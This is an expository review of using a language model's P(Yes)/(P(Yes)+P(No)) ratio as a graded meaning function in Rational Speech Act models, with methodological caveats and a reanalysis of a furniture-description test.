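# Language models as graded judges of literal truth: the yes-probability ratio and its reliability

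## What a meaning function is and why a language model might supply one

A meaning function takes a description and an object and returns a number for how true the description is of the object. Formal models of communication start from such functions because inferring what a speaker meant requires the literal meaning of the words. Researchers have mostly written these functions by hand, one small experiment at a time. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, instead used a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. They asked the model whether a description applied to an object and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the degree of truth.

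### Literal truth in a room with three objects

Jian and Siddharth introduce the problem with a room that contains a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair. The table lists six short descriptions that someone might use in that room. A 1 means the description is true of the object, and a 0 means it is false.

| Description | Small red desk | Small yellow desk | Large red chair |
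|---|---|---|---|
| "the red one" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "the yellow one" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "the small one" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "the large one" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "the desk" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "the chair" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries record whether a description is literally true, not whether it would help anybody. For example, "the red one" is equally true of the red chair and the red desk.

If a friend in the room says "the red one", literal truth rules out only the yellow desk. Most listeners would also infer that the friend means the red desk, because there is only one chair and a friend who meant it could simply have said "the chair". Working out what a speaker meant from what they chose to say is called pragmatic inference. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing literal interpretation as mapping words to possible meanings by syntax and semantics alone, without regard to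 the speaker's intentions.

Literal meaning stays separate from the model of the speaker even when the rules of conversation get complicated. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on language models and Moore's paradox (the oddity of saying "it is raining, but I don't believe it"), adds norms for what a speaker may properly assert. It puts all of these norms in the model of the speaker and leaves the literal meaning of each utterance unchanged.

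### From the table to a listener and a speaker

The meaning function is written M(u, o), where u is an utterance and o is an object. The table above lists every value of M for one room. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), uses M. Its premise is that listeners expect speakers to be informative, but no more than the task requires.

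RSA begins with a literal listener, an imaginary agent who knows the meanings of words and nothing about people:

L(o | u) ∝ M(u, o) · P(o)

The left side is the probability that this listener picks object o after hearing u. P(o) is the prior, the probability of o before anybody speaks. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that we compute the right side for every object and then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the three objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "the red one" picks the red desk with probability 1/2, the chair with probability 1/2 and the yellow desk with probability 0. A listener who hears "the chair" picks the chair with probability 1.

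The pragmatic speaker looks ahead to this listener. In the version that Jian and Siddharth use,

S(u | o) ∝ (L(o | u) / |u|)^α

S(u | o) is the probability that a speaker who has object o in mind will choose utterance u. An utterance scores higher if it makes the literal listener likely to pick the right object, and lower if it is long, where |u| is its length. The exponent α sets how strongly the speaker favours high-scoring utterances. Suppose the speaker means the chair and all six descriptions have length 1. "The chair" scores 1 and "the red one" scores 1/2, so the first is twice as likely as the second when α is 1 and eight times as likely when α is 3. At α = 0 the speaker picks at random. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) observe in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that most published models have α between 0 and 20. Modellers generally fit α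 to the data, because they have little other basis for choosing a value.

Dividing by length strongly penalizes longer descriptions. For a speaker who means the red desk, "red" scores 1/2 divided by 1, and "red desk" scores 1 divided by 2. The extra word doubles both the listener's chance of success and the length, so the two descriptions tie at every α.

A listener who understands this speaker can infer what the friend meant. With the six descriptions in the table and α at 1, the speaker says "the red one" a third of the time when they mean the red desk and a fifth of the time when they mean the chair. Weighing the two gives the desk a probability of 62.5%, which rises to 85% with α at 3. The everyday reading of "the red one" follows from a table that treats the desk and the chair alike, combined with an assumption about how people choose words.

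Errors in the meaning function M would make the model's predictions unreliable. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula splits into truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk. If M contains only zeros and ones, a description that is false of the object has probability zero, whatever α is. But Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, ran a text-only game of this kind with 302 participants, who rather often made choices that were literally false. A single such choice refutes a model that assigns it probability zero, so modellers who keep to strict truth values have to add an allowance for error.

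### Truth by degrees

Strict values of 0 or 1 are also questionable because some words apply by degree. A chair can be more or less large, and a brick-coloured desk more or less red. In *When redundancy is useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) let the meaning function return any value from 0 to 1, without otherwise changing the RSA equations. They trace the idea of graded values to the fuzzy logic of the 1960s.

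Their purpose was to explain a habit that looks wasteful. Faced with a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, speakers often ask for "the small blue pin", though "small" would do. Under a 0-or-1 function the colour word adds nothing. Suppose instead that a size word has the value 0.8 for an object it fits and 0.2 for one it does not, that a colour word has 0.99 and 0.01, and that one multiplies the values of the words in a phrase. The literal listener's probability of picking the small blue pin is then 0.67 after "small" and 0.80 after "small blue", so the colour word is useful after all. (The table that Degen and colleagues print has 0.48 and 0.50 instead, the figures one gets by exponentiating the values before rescaling them. The direction is the same but the gap is far smaller, so with graded values it matters a good deal how they enter the formula.)

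Degen and colleagues used people's ratings to set the values of M in an experiment on fruit and vegetables in ordinary and odd colours. Participants moved a slider to show how typical an object was for a phrase, and the average rating became the value of M. "Banana" got 0.98 for a yellow banana, 0.66 for a brown one and 0.42 for a blue one. The best version of the model combined these ratings with a fixed amount of noise for each type of word, and its predictions correlated with speakers' choices at 0.94. This good fit does not make typicality the same thing as truth, because the model's equations work equally well with either. "Banana" is still literally true of a blue banana, despite the low rating. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a framework for figurative language, uses another quantity between 0 and 1 in place of M, a function that varies with the speaker's rhetorical strategy.

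The ratings were also laborious to collect. Covering seven kinds of food took three rating studies and 814 pairings of a phrase with an object or colour. Degen and colleagues had people rate whole phrases because there is no straightforward way to derive the value of "blue banana" from the values of "blue" and "banana".

### Where hand-written functions give out

A meaning function written by hand needs no participants and is exact within its own vocabulary. Jian and Siddharth wrote one for furniture as an alternative to the language model. Under their rule, a description is false if it contains a word for a feature that the object lacks, and true otherwise. For example, "a green thing" is false of a grey chair.

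The rule easily fails on ordinary English. "The small grey chair that is not facing forwards" is true of a small grey chair that faces backwards, but the rule finds the word "forwards" and returns false. Synonyms cause less obvious errors. "A tiny green table" is a natural description of a small green desk, but neither "tiny" nor "table" is in the rule's vocabulary. Because the rule never treats a word outside its vocabulary as a contradiction, it would also accept the phrase for a large green desk. A list of synonyms fixes this case, and Jian and Siddharth consider that sufficient for furniture that varies only in type, colour, size and orientation, but nobody can list every phrasing in advance for open conversation.

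Attempts to learn the meaning function from data predate current language models. In *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, Monroe and Potts (2015) replaced the hand-built lexicon with numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model reproduces human descriptions. These weights reflect how people tend to speak as well as what is literally true. In a toy demonstration, neither of the two training examples showed anyone with both a beard and glasses, and the trained model treated "beard" as a signal that a person had no glasses. Monroe and Potts note that more examples would correct this error.

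Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, trained a small neural network as the literal listener. It learned from ordinary picture captions to pick the captioned scene over a randomly chosen one. A speaker that reasoned about this listener led human partners to the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 69% for existing techniques. With this approach, RSA no longer needed hand-written grammars, but the network still had to learn from captioned examples of the kind of scene being described.

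### What a language model adds

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes three ways to supply the ingredients of a model like RSA. Modellers can specify them by hand, which limits the model to the cases they thought of. They can run experiments with people, which is expensive and cumbersome. Or they can query a general-purpose language model, which is already trained on text about nearly everything and can handle "tiny", "table" and "not facing forwards" without special preparation. A language model can also take a whole phrase such as "blue banana" as input, so nobody has to compute the phrase's meaning from its parts.

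A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To write a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. If the prompt (the text the user supplies at the start) states a description and an object and asks whether the description applies to the object, much of the probability should fall on "Yes" and "No". A researcher with access to the distribution can read both probabilities without generating a reply. The yes-probability ratio, P(Yes) divided by P(Yes) + P(No), is a value between 0 and 1 that can be used directly as M(u, o).

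A language model can also serve as the listener directly, without M. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this with a party game in which players place a clue such as "early winter" on a scale from hot to cold. For models with readable probabilities, the paper takes L(o | u) from the next-token probabilities of the numbers on the scale, assuming that a language model has already learned the basic meanings of words. Adding RSA reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy in locating the target. The model's supposedly literal guesses may already have been pragmatic, though the paper raises a different possibility, that they were overconfident.

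Asking about truth, one object at a time, helps separate the literal stage from the pragmatic one, because the prompt need not mention the other objects that a pragmatic listener would compare. The answer may still not be literal, though. Language models learn from text that people wrote to be understood, and a model might give "the red one" a low score for the chair just because people seldom describe a chair that way. RSA would then apply pragmatic reasoning to a score that already reflected some. Human judgments may have the same problem. Scontras and colleagues cite several researchers who think a person's truth judgment is better understood as a decision about whether a speaker would use the sentence.

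Language models have had mixed results as judges of truth inside such systems. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) models a barista who has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay and is asked "Do you have iced tea?". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied various parts of the reasoning. Its ratings of each option's usefulness correlated with human ratings at 0.92. Its truth judgements were reliable for a plain "yes" or "no" but less so for answers that mentioned particular drinks. Some versions of the barista model that relied on these judgements offered the irrelevant drink too often, which people hardly ever did.

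In a 2026 paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues used an older model, GPT-3.5, within a program to judge whether candidate descriptions were true of various coloured shapes. The program was supposed to stop once it found a description that fitted only the target shape. With four other shapes present, it often continued after a human annotator would have stopped it, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had misjudged some of the descriptions. The judgements also changed with the wording of the prompt. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest stronger models or special training as remedies. GPT-3.5 passed only true or false to the program's later steps, which therefore treated close calls and obvious ones alike, whereas the yes-probability ratio preserves the difference.

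## How the ratio is read from the model's next-token probabilities

Computing the ratio takes one run of the model and a little arithmetic. Some seemingly minor choices, such as which spellings of "Yes" to count, can change the result.

### From a filled template to a number

The first step is to fill in a prompt template. Jian and Siddharth's template opens with the question "Does the description apply to the object?" and then gives three solved examples, each with a description, an object and the answer on its own line. One example pairs a sentence about a green sofa facing left with a matching sofa and answers "Yes". The next pairs the same sentence with a grey sofa and answers "No". A fourth case gives the description and object to be judged and stops where the answer should begin. After the three examples, a bare "Yes" or "No" is the most natural continuation.

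The second step is to run the model on this text. Jian and Siddharth used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, with software that exposes its token probabilities. In a single pass over the prompt, the model computes a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the total gives the next-token distribution.

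The third step is to collect the probabilities of the answer tokens. There are usually several for each answer, because the vocabulary has separate entries for "Yes", "yes" and "YES", and for the same words with a space in front. Suppose the distribution after some prompt looks like this:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "Yes" with a leading space | 0.30 |
| "yes" | 0.02 |
| "No" | 0.16 |
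| "No" with a leading space | 0.02 |
| everything else | 0.10 |

The forms of "Yes" add up to 0.72 and the forms of "No" to 0.18, so the ratio is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. A program that counts only the first form of each word gets 0.40 / 0.56 = 0.71. The second ratio is lower because the model in this example splits the probability of "Yes" between two spellings but puts most of the probability of "No" on one.

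Jian and Siddharth do not say which spellings they counted. Their template ends with a line break, which favours "Yes" without a leading space, whereas a template ending with "Answer:" would favour the form with the space. A program written for one template may therefore miss most of the probability under another.

A matching rule can also count too many tokens. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three language models judge their own answers to mathematics problems, and defined the ratio over sets of "YES" and "NO" tokens. In the vocabulary of one model, Google's Gemma 3, a rule that accepts anything beginning with "no" matches 765 tokens, including "not" and "November". Gulati and Wunder compared this kind of matching with exact matching and found almost no difference in how well the ratio separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the probability that a randomly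 chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, changed by at most 0.0011. This is presumably because words like "November" have almost no probability after a prompt that demands a verdict.

### The ratio as a function of the log-odds

Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by P(Yes) puts it in another form:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), where ℓ = ln(P(Yes) / P(No))

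Here ℓ is the log-odds, and 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0 give a ratio of 0.5, log-odds of 2.2 give 0.90, and log-odds of −2.2 give 0.10. If each answer has only one token, ℓ is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. The ratio then depends on only two of the 128,000 logits.

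The log-odds are easier to work with near the ends of the scale. Ratios of 0.99 and 0.9999 look nearly identical, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

The ratio also depends on temperature, a setting that divides every logit by a constant before the software turns the logits into probabilities. People raise it to make generated text more varied. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so a ratio of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1, log-odds of 2.20) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1, log-odds of 1.10). A rule that accepts ratios of 0.8 or more would therefore accept this description at a temperature of 1 and reject it at 2. Changing the temperature does not change the order of cases or which side of 0.5 each one falls on.

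When each answer has several spellings, a temperature of 2 only approximately halves the log-odds, because temperature acts on each token separately. In the example above, the odds are 4 to 1, so halving the log-odds would give a ratio of 0.67. Applying a temperature of 2 to the individual tokens gives 0.71, because flattening the distribution increases the relative probability of the answer with more spellings.

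Software differs in whether it reports probabilities before or after applying the temperature. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to detect moral themes in text. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose its most probable token, and still obtained graded probabilities, so the interface they used evidently reports probabilities before applying the temperature. Anyone who publishes a ratio should state the temperature and, if possible, whether the probabilities were reported before or after applying it.

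### Earlier and other uses of the formula

The formula is older than its use in models of communication. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), introduced a closely related score, P(True). After a model answers a question, the researchers show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of "True" as the score. They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Answers that scored above 0.5 were right more often than answers overall.

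P(True) usually concerns facts about the world, while a meaning function concerns how well a description fits an object. P(True) also has a model judge its own work, which Kadavath and colleagues found harder because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. A meaning function could have the same problem if the judging model also wrote the descriptions, as it did for some of Jian and Siddharth's material.

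P(True) is still in use. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), for example, separately varies the language of the question, the answer and the request for a verdict.

The exact formula that Jian and Siddharth use appeared later in 2022 in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, which describes UniEval, a program that grades machine-written text. UniEval turns each quality into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and uses the ratio as the score. One model can therefore grade coherence, consistency and other qualities by answering a different question for each.

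*Generative Verifiers* (2024) trains a model to answer "Yes" after correct solutions to problems and "No" after incorrect ones, then ranks new solutions by P(Yes) rather than the ratio. After this training, the two words should take up nearly all the probability, so P(Yes) should nearly equal the ratio. Without that training, the two values can differ widely.

### Residual mass

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.06. The ratio is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. If a different prompt gives 0.0009 and 0.0001, the ratio is again 0.90. The residual mass, the probability of everything other than the two answers, is 0.40 in the first case and 0.999 in the second, so the second ratio compares two answers that the model would almost never produce.

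Probability that doesn't go to "Yes" or "No" may go to the start of a sentence ("The description…"), a formatting mark or a refusal. It may also go to "Partly", which could be the best answer when the question is whether a brick-coloured desk is red. If "Partly" has a probability of 0.5, "Yes" 0.3 and "No" 0.2, the ratio is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and the calculation leaves out the most likely reply.

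One might therefore prefer the raw P(Yes), which falls when the model is not really answering. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, had expected something similar. They thought that raw probabilities might let a model express general uncertainty, and tested the idea on multiple-choice questions with the labels A to D. Each prompt contained three solved examples, but they wrote it in four formats and measured how much probability the four labels received in total:

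| Type of model | Instructions, then "Correct Answer:" | No instructions, then "The correct answer is" | Instructions, then "The label of the correct answer choice is" | Instructions, then an answer tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.002 |

Base models are trained only to continue text, instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests, and reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. On the same questions, one instruction-tuned model put 99% of its probability on the labels in one format and 26% in another, so an unfamiliar tag could reduce a raw score by about three-quarters.

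Müller and colleagues concluded that raw probabilities mostly reflect whether the model follows the answer format. Dividing by the total made the scores agree much better with actual accuracy, which they illustrate with a Mistral base model. The improvement must be much smaller for an instruction-tuned model under the best prompt, because little probability falls on tokens other than the answers.

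This is good evidence for the ratio over the raw probability, although it comes from four labels rather than "Yes" and "No". Normalising has a further advantage in a model of communication. The literal listener compares objects for a given utterance, so if the residual mass is the same for every object, it cancels, and raw and normalised scores give identical predictions. If it varies, the raw scores distort the comparison. Suppose that "the red one" has a ratio of 0.90 for both the desk and the chair, but that "Yes" and "No" together receive 0.90 of the probability for the desk and 0.30 for the chair. The raw scores are then 0.81 and 0.27, and the listener would pick the desk three times as often as the chair because of a difference unrelated to redness.

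Normalising hides the warning sign of a low total probability across the labels. Müller and colleagues measured this total first, chose the prompt with the highest value and only then normalised. Researchers who use the ratio can do the same and record P(Yes) + P(No) beside every score. Müller and colleagues also used structured decoding, in which the software blocks every token except the permitted labels. This guarantees a label, but they caution that forcing the format on a model that has not understood the task yields answers that look valid but mean little.

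### When the interface shows only twenty tokens

A researcher who runs an open model can usually inspect the whole distribution. Commercial interfaces that report probabilities typically return only the 20 most probable tokens. If "Yes" is among them and "No" is not, the ratio's denominator is incomplete. Some models give no usable token probabilities and need other methods.

The list still limits how large the missing probability can be, because a token outside the top 20 cannot be more probable than the one in 20th place. If the 20th token has probability q and "No" has a single spelling, the true ratio lies between P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + q) and 1. With P(Yes) at 0.97 and q at 0.0001, the range is 0.9999 to 1, so the missing token has almost no effect. But with P(Yes) at 0.002 and q at 0.001, the range is 0.67 to 1. If "No" has several missing spellings, each could have a probability of up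 to q, which widens the range further.

Instruction-tuned models are often in the harmless situation. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that when the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it began solving mathematics problems, its most likely first token had an average probability of 0.995 and the 20th most likely about 0.0000003. The base version spread its probability more widely. A model that has settled on "Yes" could well show similarly concentrated probabilities, though the paper measured the openings of worked solutions rather than verdicts.

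In *MoVa*, Chen and colleagues deal with a missing answer by assigning 1.0 to the one that is present. Their labels are 1 for "this moral theme is present" and 0 for "absent". If the model chooses 1 and 0 is not in the top 20, the final score is 1.0. If it chooses 0 and 1 is missing, their formula gives a score of 0. (The paper's worked example has a slip here: it describes the second situation, for the theme of fairness, and prints 1.0. Anyone copying the method should follow the formula.)

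Gulati and Wunder had the full distributions, so they could test how much such a cut-off changes the results. They discarded everything below the top 20 tokens, recomputed the ratio from the remaining verdict tokens, and compared the two versions. If only one verdict remained, the ratio was exactly 1 or 0, as in *MoVa*. If neither remained, they assigned 0.5. The largest change in AUROC across six combinations of model and dataset was 0.00009. The 0.5 rule applied to at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any combination, and to none in four of the six.

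The audit is reassuring for ranking answers. A meaning function also uses the ratio's actual value, and a change from 0.98 to 1 does not affect AUROC unless it changes the order. An exact 0 is especially problematic because it causes the same problem in RSA as strict truth values, and its log-odds are infinite. Replacing the missing probability with q or a small constant avoids an exact 0.

Both answers can be missing much more often with other models. Müller and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B on 25,316 questions and found no label in the top 20 tokens for any of them, under any of the four formats. Filling the gaps with 0.5 would have given every question the same score. When so many labels are missing, the sensible response is to change the prompt or the model.

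### When the first token differs from the written answer

The procedure assumes that the first token is the answer. Two studies from 2024 tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions by comparing models' full replies with the label that had the highest first-token probability. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the first token heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write. The paper expresses particular concern about sensitive topics, where a model is likely to refuse. A refusal begins with a word such as "I" or "Sorry", but the first-token method still records the most probable label as the model's choice. First-token scores were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt than the written replies were.

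*Look at the Text* (2024) followed this up by altering the questions in various ways. The written answers were more stable than the first-token answers. The two were about equally stable when they agreed, but of the models tested, only Mistral's showed this. The paper strongly cautions against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

The problem gets worse as the residual mass grows. If "Yes" and "No" together have 99% of the probability, the written reply will nearly always begin with one of them, and the two methods can disagree only if the rest of the reply contradicts that first word. If they have 10%, the reply will usually begin with something else. Jian and Siddharth use solved examples, which push the model towards the first situation, but they do not report the combined probability. A simple check is to generate full replies for a sample of cases and count how often they agree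 with the ratio ("Yes" above 0.5, "No" below).

Another remedy is to let the model write its reply, then find the "True" or "False" token in it and read the probability at that position. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, include this version of P(True) among 34 ways of scoring answers from models that process images and text. They note that the ordinary version is not designed for models that think before they answer.

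With reasoning models, the ratio after the chain of thought is the probability of "Yes" given that particular chain, and a different chain might have led to "No". The chain often determines the verdict before the model states it. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early in their reasoning, after which almost all of the probability fell on a single label. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options during their reasoning, and their final probabilities remained more spread out. To get a single degree of truth from a reasoning model, one would have to average the ratio over many chains, which takes far more compute than one pass.

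### What two tokens leave out

Even when the model answers immediately and the interface shows every next-token probability, the ratio captures very little of what the model has computed. Just before the model gives its verdict, its internal state consists of thousands of numbers, called activations. Gulati and Wunder asked whether these contain information about correctness that is not reflected in the probabilities of the two answer tokens.

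The researchers used three open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters and two sets of problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the harder MATH. Each model solved a problem and then judged its own solution, and the ratio came from that judgment. The researchers then fed the same judging prompt through the model again and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Using about 7,000 solutions that they had marked right or wrong, they selected the 32 heads that best separated the two groups and trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict correctness from their activations. They then scored new solutions with both the ratio and the probe.

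The last two columns below show the share of all wrong answers that a person would catch by checking only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores.

| Model and problems | Wrong answers | AUROC, ratio | AUROC, probe | Errors caught, ratio | Errors caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 31% | 40% |
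| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8% | 10% |

The probe caught more errors in all six cases and had the higher AUROC in five. In the exception, Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the AUROC difference was within the margin of error. The gains at the bottom of the table are small partly because checking 5% of the answers can catch at most about 10% of the errors when half of the answers are wrong. The probe reached that limit.

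So the activations held information that the ratio did not capture, but the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of marked answers and the ratio used none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would apply the same training to the ratio and other visible features. Some of the missing information may be superficial. A detector that used only seven surface features, such as a solution's length and number of digits, scored 0.771 on MATH, compared with 0.696 for Llama's ratio, even though it was trained on the other set of problems.

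The probe also generalized poorly. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the ratio outperformed it in five of six cases. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and permitted answer length, so the change of problems may not be the only cause. A score that needs no retraining has an obvious advantage for a meaning function that has to handle unfamiliar descriptions.

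The same study supports using the ratio instead of the plain verdict. Recording only the model's "YES" or "NO" lowers AUROC for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K from 0.873 to 0.582, and the other five cases also show large drops.

However, between 68% and 96% of the ratios, depending on the model and the problems, were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1. They can still be ranked, because 0.991 is lower than 0.998, but in a meaning function both would count as plainly true. Extreme scores are reasonable for mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, but these results give no reason to expect a middling score for a borderline case such as a brick-coloured desk.

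## The furniture test: a language model against human labels and a hand-written rule

In 2024, Jian and Siddharth ran the first detailed test of the yes-probability ratio as a meaning function, using descriptions of furniture. The furniture in their data varies in only four ways, so people can label nearly any description as true or false, and a hand-written rule can compete with the model. The model they tested has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so its error rates don't measure what newer models can do.

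### The scenes and the descriptions

The scenes come from TUNA, a collection of descriptions that people typed in an online experiment. In the scenes used here, a participant saw seven pictures and described one of them, the target, to distinguish it from the other six. *XML Format Guidelines for the TUNA Corpus* (Gatt, van der Sluis and van Deemter, 2008) lists the features of the furniture. Each object is a chair, sofa, desk or fan. It is blue, red, green or grey; it is large or small; and it faces left, right, forwards or backwards.

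Jian and Siddharth took 420 furniture scenes and described every object with a phrase such as "a large, grey desk facing forwards". They made each of the seven objects in a scene the target in turn. This gave 2,940 reference games, in which a speaker has to pick out one object for a listener.

The number of different games is probably much smaller. According to Gatt and colleagues, each participant completed seven furniture trials with a single target, and each file records one trial by one participant. The 420 scenes therefore appear to be the same seven scenes, each shown to 60 people. TUNA shuffled the positions of the pictures each time, but Jian and Siddharth's phrases leave position out. Ignoring the order in which a prompt lists the objects, there may be only 49 different games (seven scenes with seven possible targets each).

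The descriptions came from two sources. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote some of them itself, when given a prompt that listed the seven objects and asked it to identify one in as few words as possible. The paper names this model, but the file in its reference list is Llama 3.1 8B, a later release, so the exact version is uncertain. To get many descriptions per target, the researchers used beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial sentences one token at a time and keeps only the most probable results at each step. For an earlier version of the study, described in the master's thesis *Analysing the Communicative Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Jian (2024) kept 60 sentences beginning with "a" and 20 beginning with "the", then removed near-duplicates.

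A program assembled the other descriptions from every combination of features that fits at least one object in the scene, using "thing" wherever the type was missing, as in "a grey thing facing forwards". A description can include or omit each of an object's four features, so 2⁴ = 16 assembled descriptions are true of each object, from "a thing" to the phrase with all four features.

### The template and the rule

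The prompt for the ratio asks its question only once, at the top, and never requests a one-word answer. Four numbered items follow:

| Item | Description | Object | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That's a green sofa facing left. | small, green sofa facing to the left | Yes |
| 2 | That's a green sofa facing left. | small, grey sofa facing to the left | No |
| 3 | A fan. | large, grey fan facing backwards | Yes |
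| 4 | the description to be judged | the object to be judged | left empty |

Item 3 shows that a true description can leave out most of an object's features. Jian and Siddharth also tried a version with six solved examples.

The competing meaning function is the hand-written rule, which rejects a description if any word in it names a feature the object lacks. The furniture has 14 possible features (four types, four colours, two sizes and four orientations). Each object has four of these and lacks the other ten.

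The rule accepts any text that contradicts nothing, including fragments, so Jian removed outputs such as "a large" before applying it. The thesis also lists synonyms for the rule, treating "table" as "desk", "tiny" and "little" as "small", and "facing the wall" as facing backwards. Jian compiled the list by reading the model's descriptions. This gave the rule an advantage, because its vocabulary came from the same kind of material it was used to judge. A perfect score on the assembled descriptions was nearly guaranteed because the program that generated them used the same 14 features as the rule.

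### Accuracy against human labels

Jian and Siddharth compared both methods with human labels on four sets of description-object pairs. They counted a pair as true if its ratio was at least 0.6 with the three-example prompt, or at least 0.8 with the six-example prompt. They chose these thresholds because they worked best. Each cell in the table gives the results for three examples, six examples and the rule, in that order. Precision is the share of pairs the method judged true that people had also labelled true. Recall is the share of pairs people had labelled true that the method also judged true.

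| Set | Pairs | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written 1 | 2,056 | 0.997 / 0.991 / 0.999 | 0.992 / 0.973 / 0.996 | 0.988 / 0.976 / 0.996 |
| Model-written 2 | 2,056 | 0.987 / 0.972 / 0.999 | 0.925 / 0.875 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.966 / 0.996 |
| Assembled 1 | 497 | 0.956 / 0.966 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.970 / 1.000 | 0.804 / 0.875 / 1.000 |
| Assembled 2 | 602 | 0.952 / 0.938 / 1.000 | 0.966 / 0.830 / 1.000 | 0.768 / 0.830 / 1.000 |

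Averaged over the four sets, the ratio's accuracy is 97.3% with three examples and 96.7% with six, compared with 99.9% for the rule. These similar figures are weak evidence that the ratio is almost as good as the rule, because most of the pairs are false and a method can score well on such data by rejecting nearly everything.

Each assembled set has seven objects and 16 true descriptions of each, which makes 112 true pairs. The reported recalls match this number: 90 out of 112 is 0.804, and 86 out of 112 is 0.768. A program that always answered "No" would therefore judge 385 of the 497 pairs in the first set correctly (77.5%) and 490 of the 602 in the second (81.4%). The figures for the model-written sets are less consistent with each other, but they imply that between 12% and 18% of those pairs are true, so always answering "No" would score between 82% and 88%.

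Working back from the reported figures gives the number of errors of each kind:

| | True pairs accepted | True pairs rejected | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled 1, three examples | 90 | 22 | 0 |
| Assembled 1, six examples | 98 | 14 | 3 |
| Assembled 2, three examples | 86 | 26 | 3 |
| Assembled 2, six examples | 93 | 19 | 19 |

With three examples, the model almost never accepted a false description but rejected about a fifth of the true ones. These rejections matter more in an RSA model than the overall accuracy suggests, because a true description that scores near zero for an object cannot guide a literal listener to it.

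Jian and Siddharth prefer the three-example prompt, which has higher average accuracy and higher precision on every set. But with the six-example prompt, the model accepted more of the true pairs in both assembled sets and was more accurate on the first. One way to allow for the shortage of true pairs is to use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true pairs accepted and the share of false pairs rejected. Always answering "No" scores 50% on this measure. The three-example prompt scores 90% on the first assembled set and 88% on the second, while the six-example prompt scores 93% and 90%. The choice between the prompts depends on whether missing a true pair or accepting a false one does more harm.

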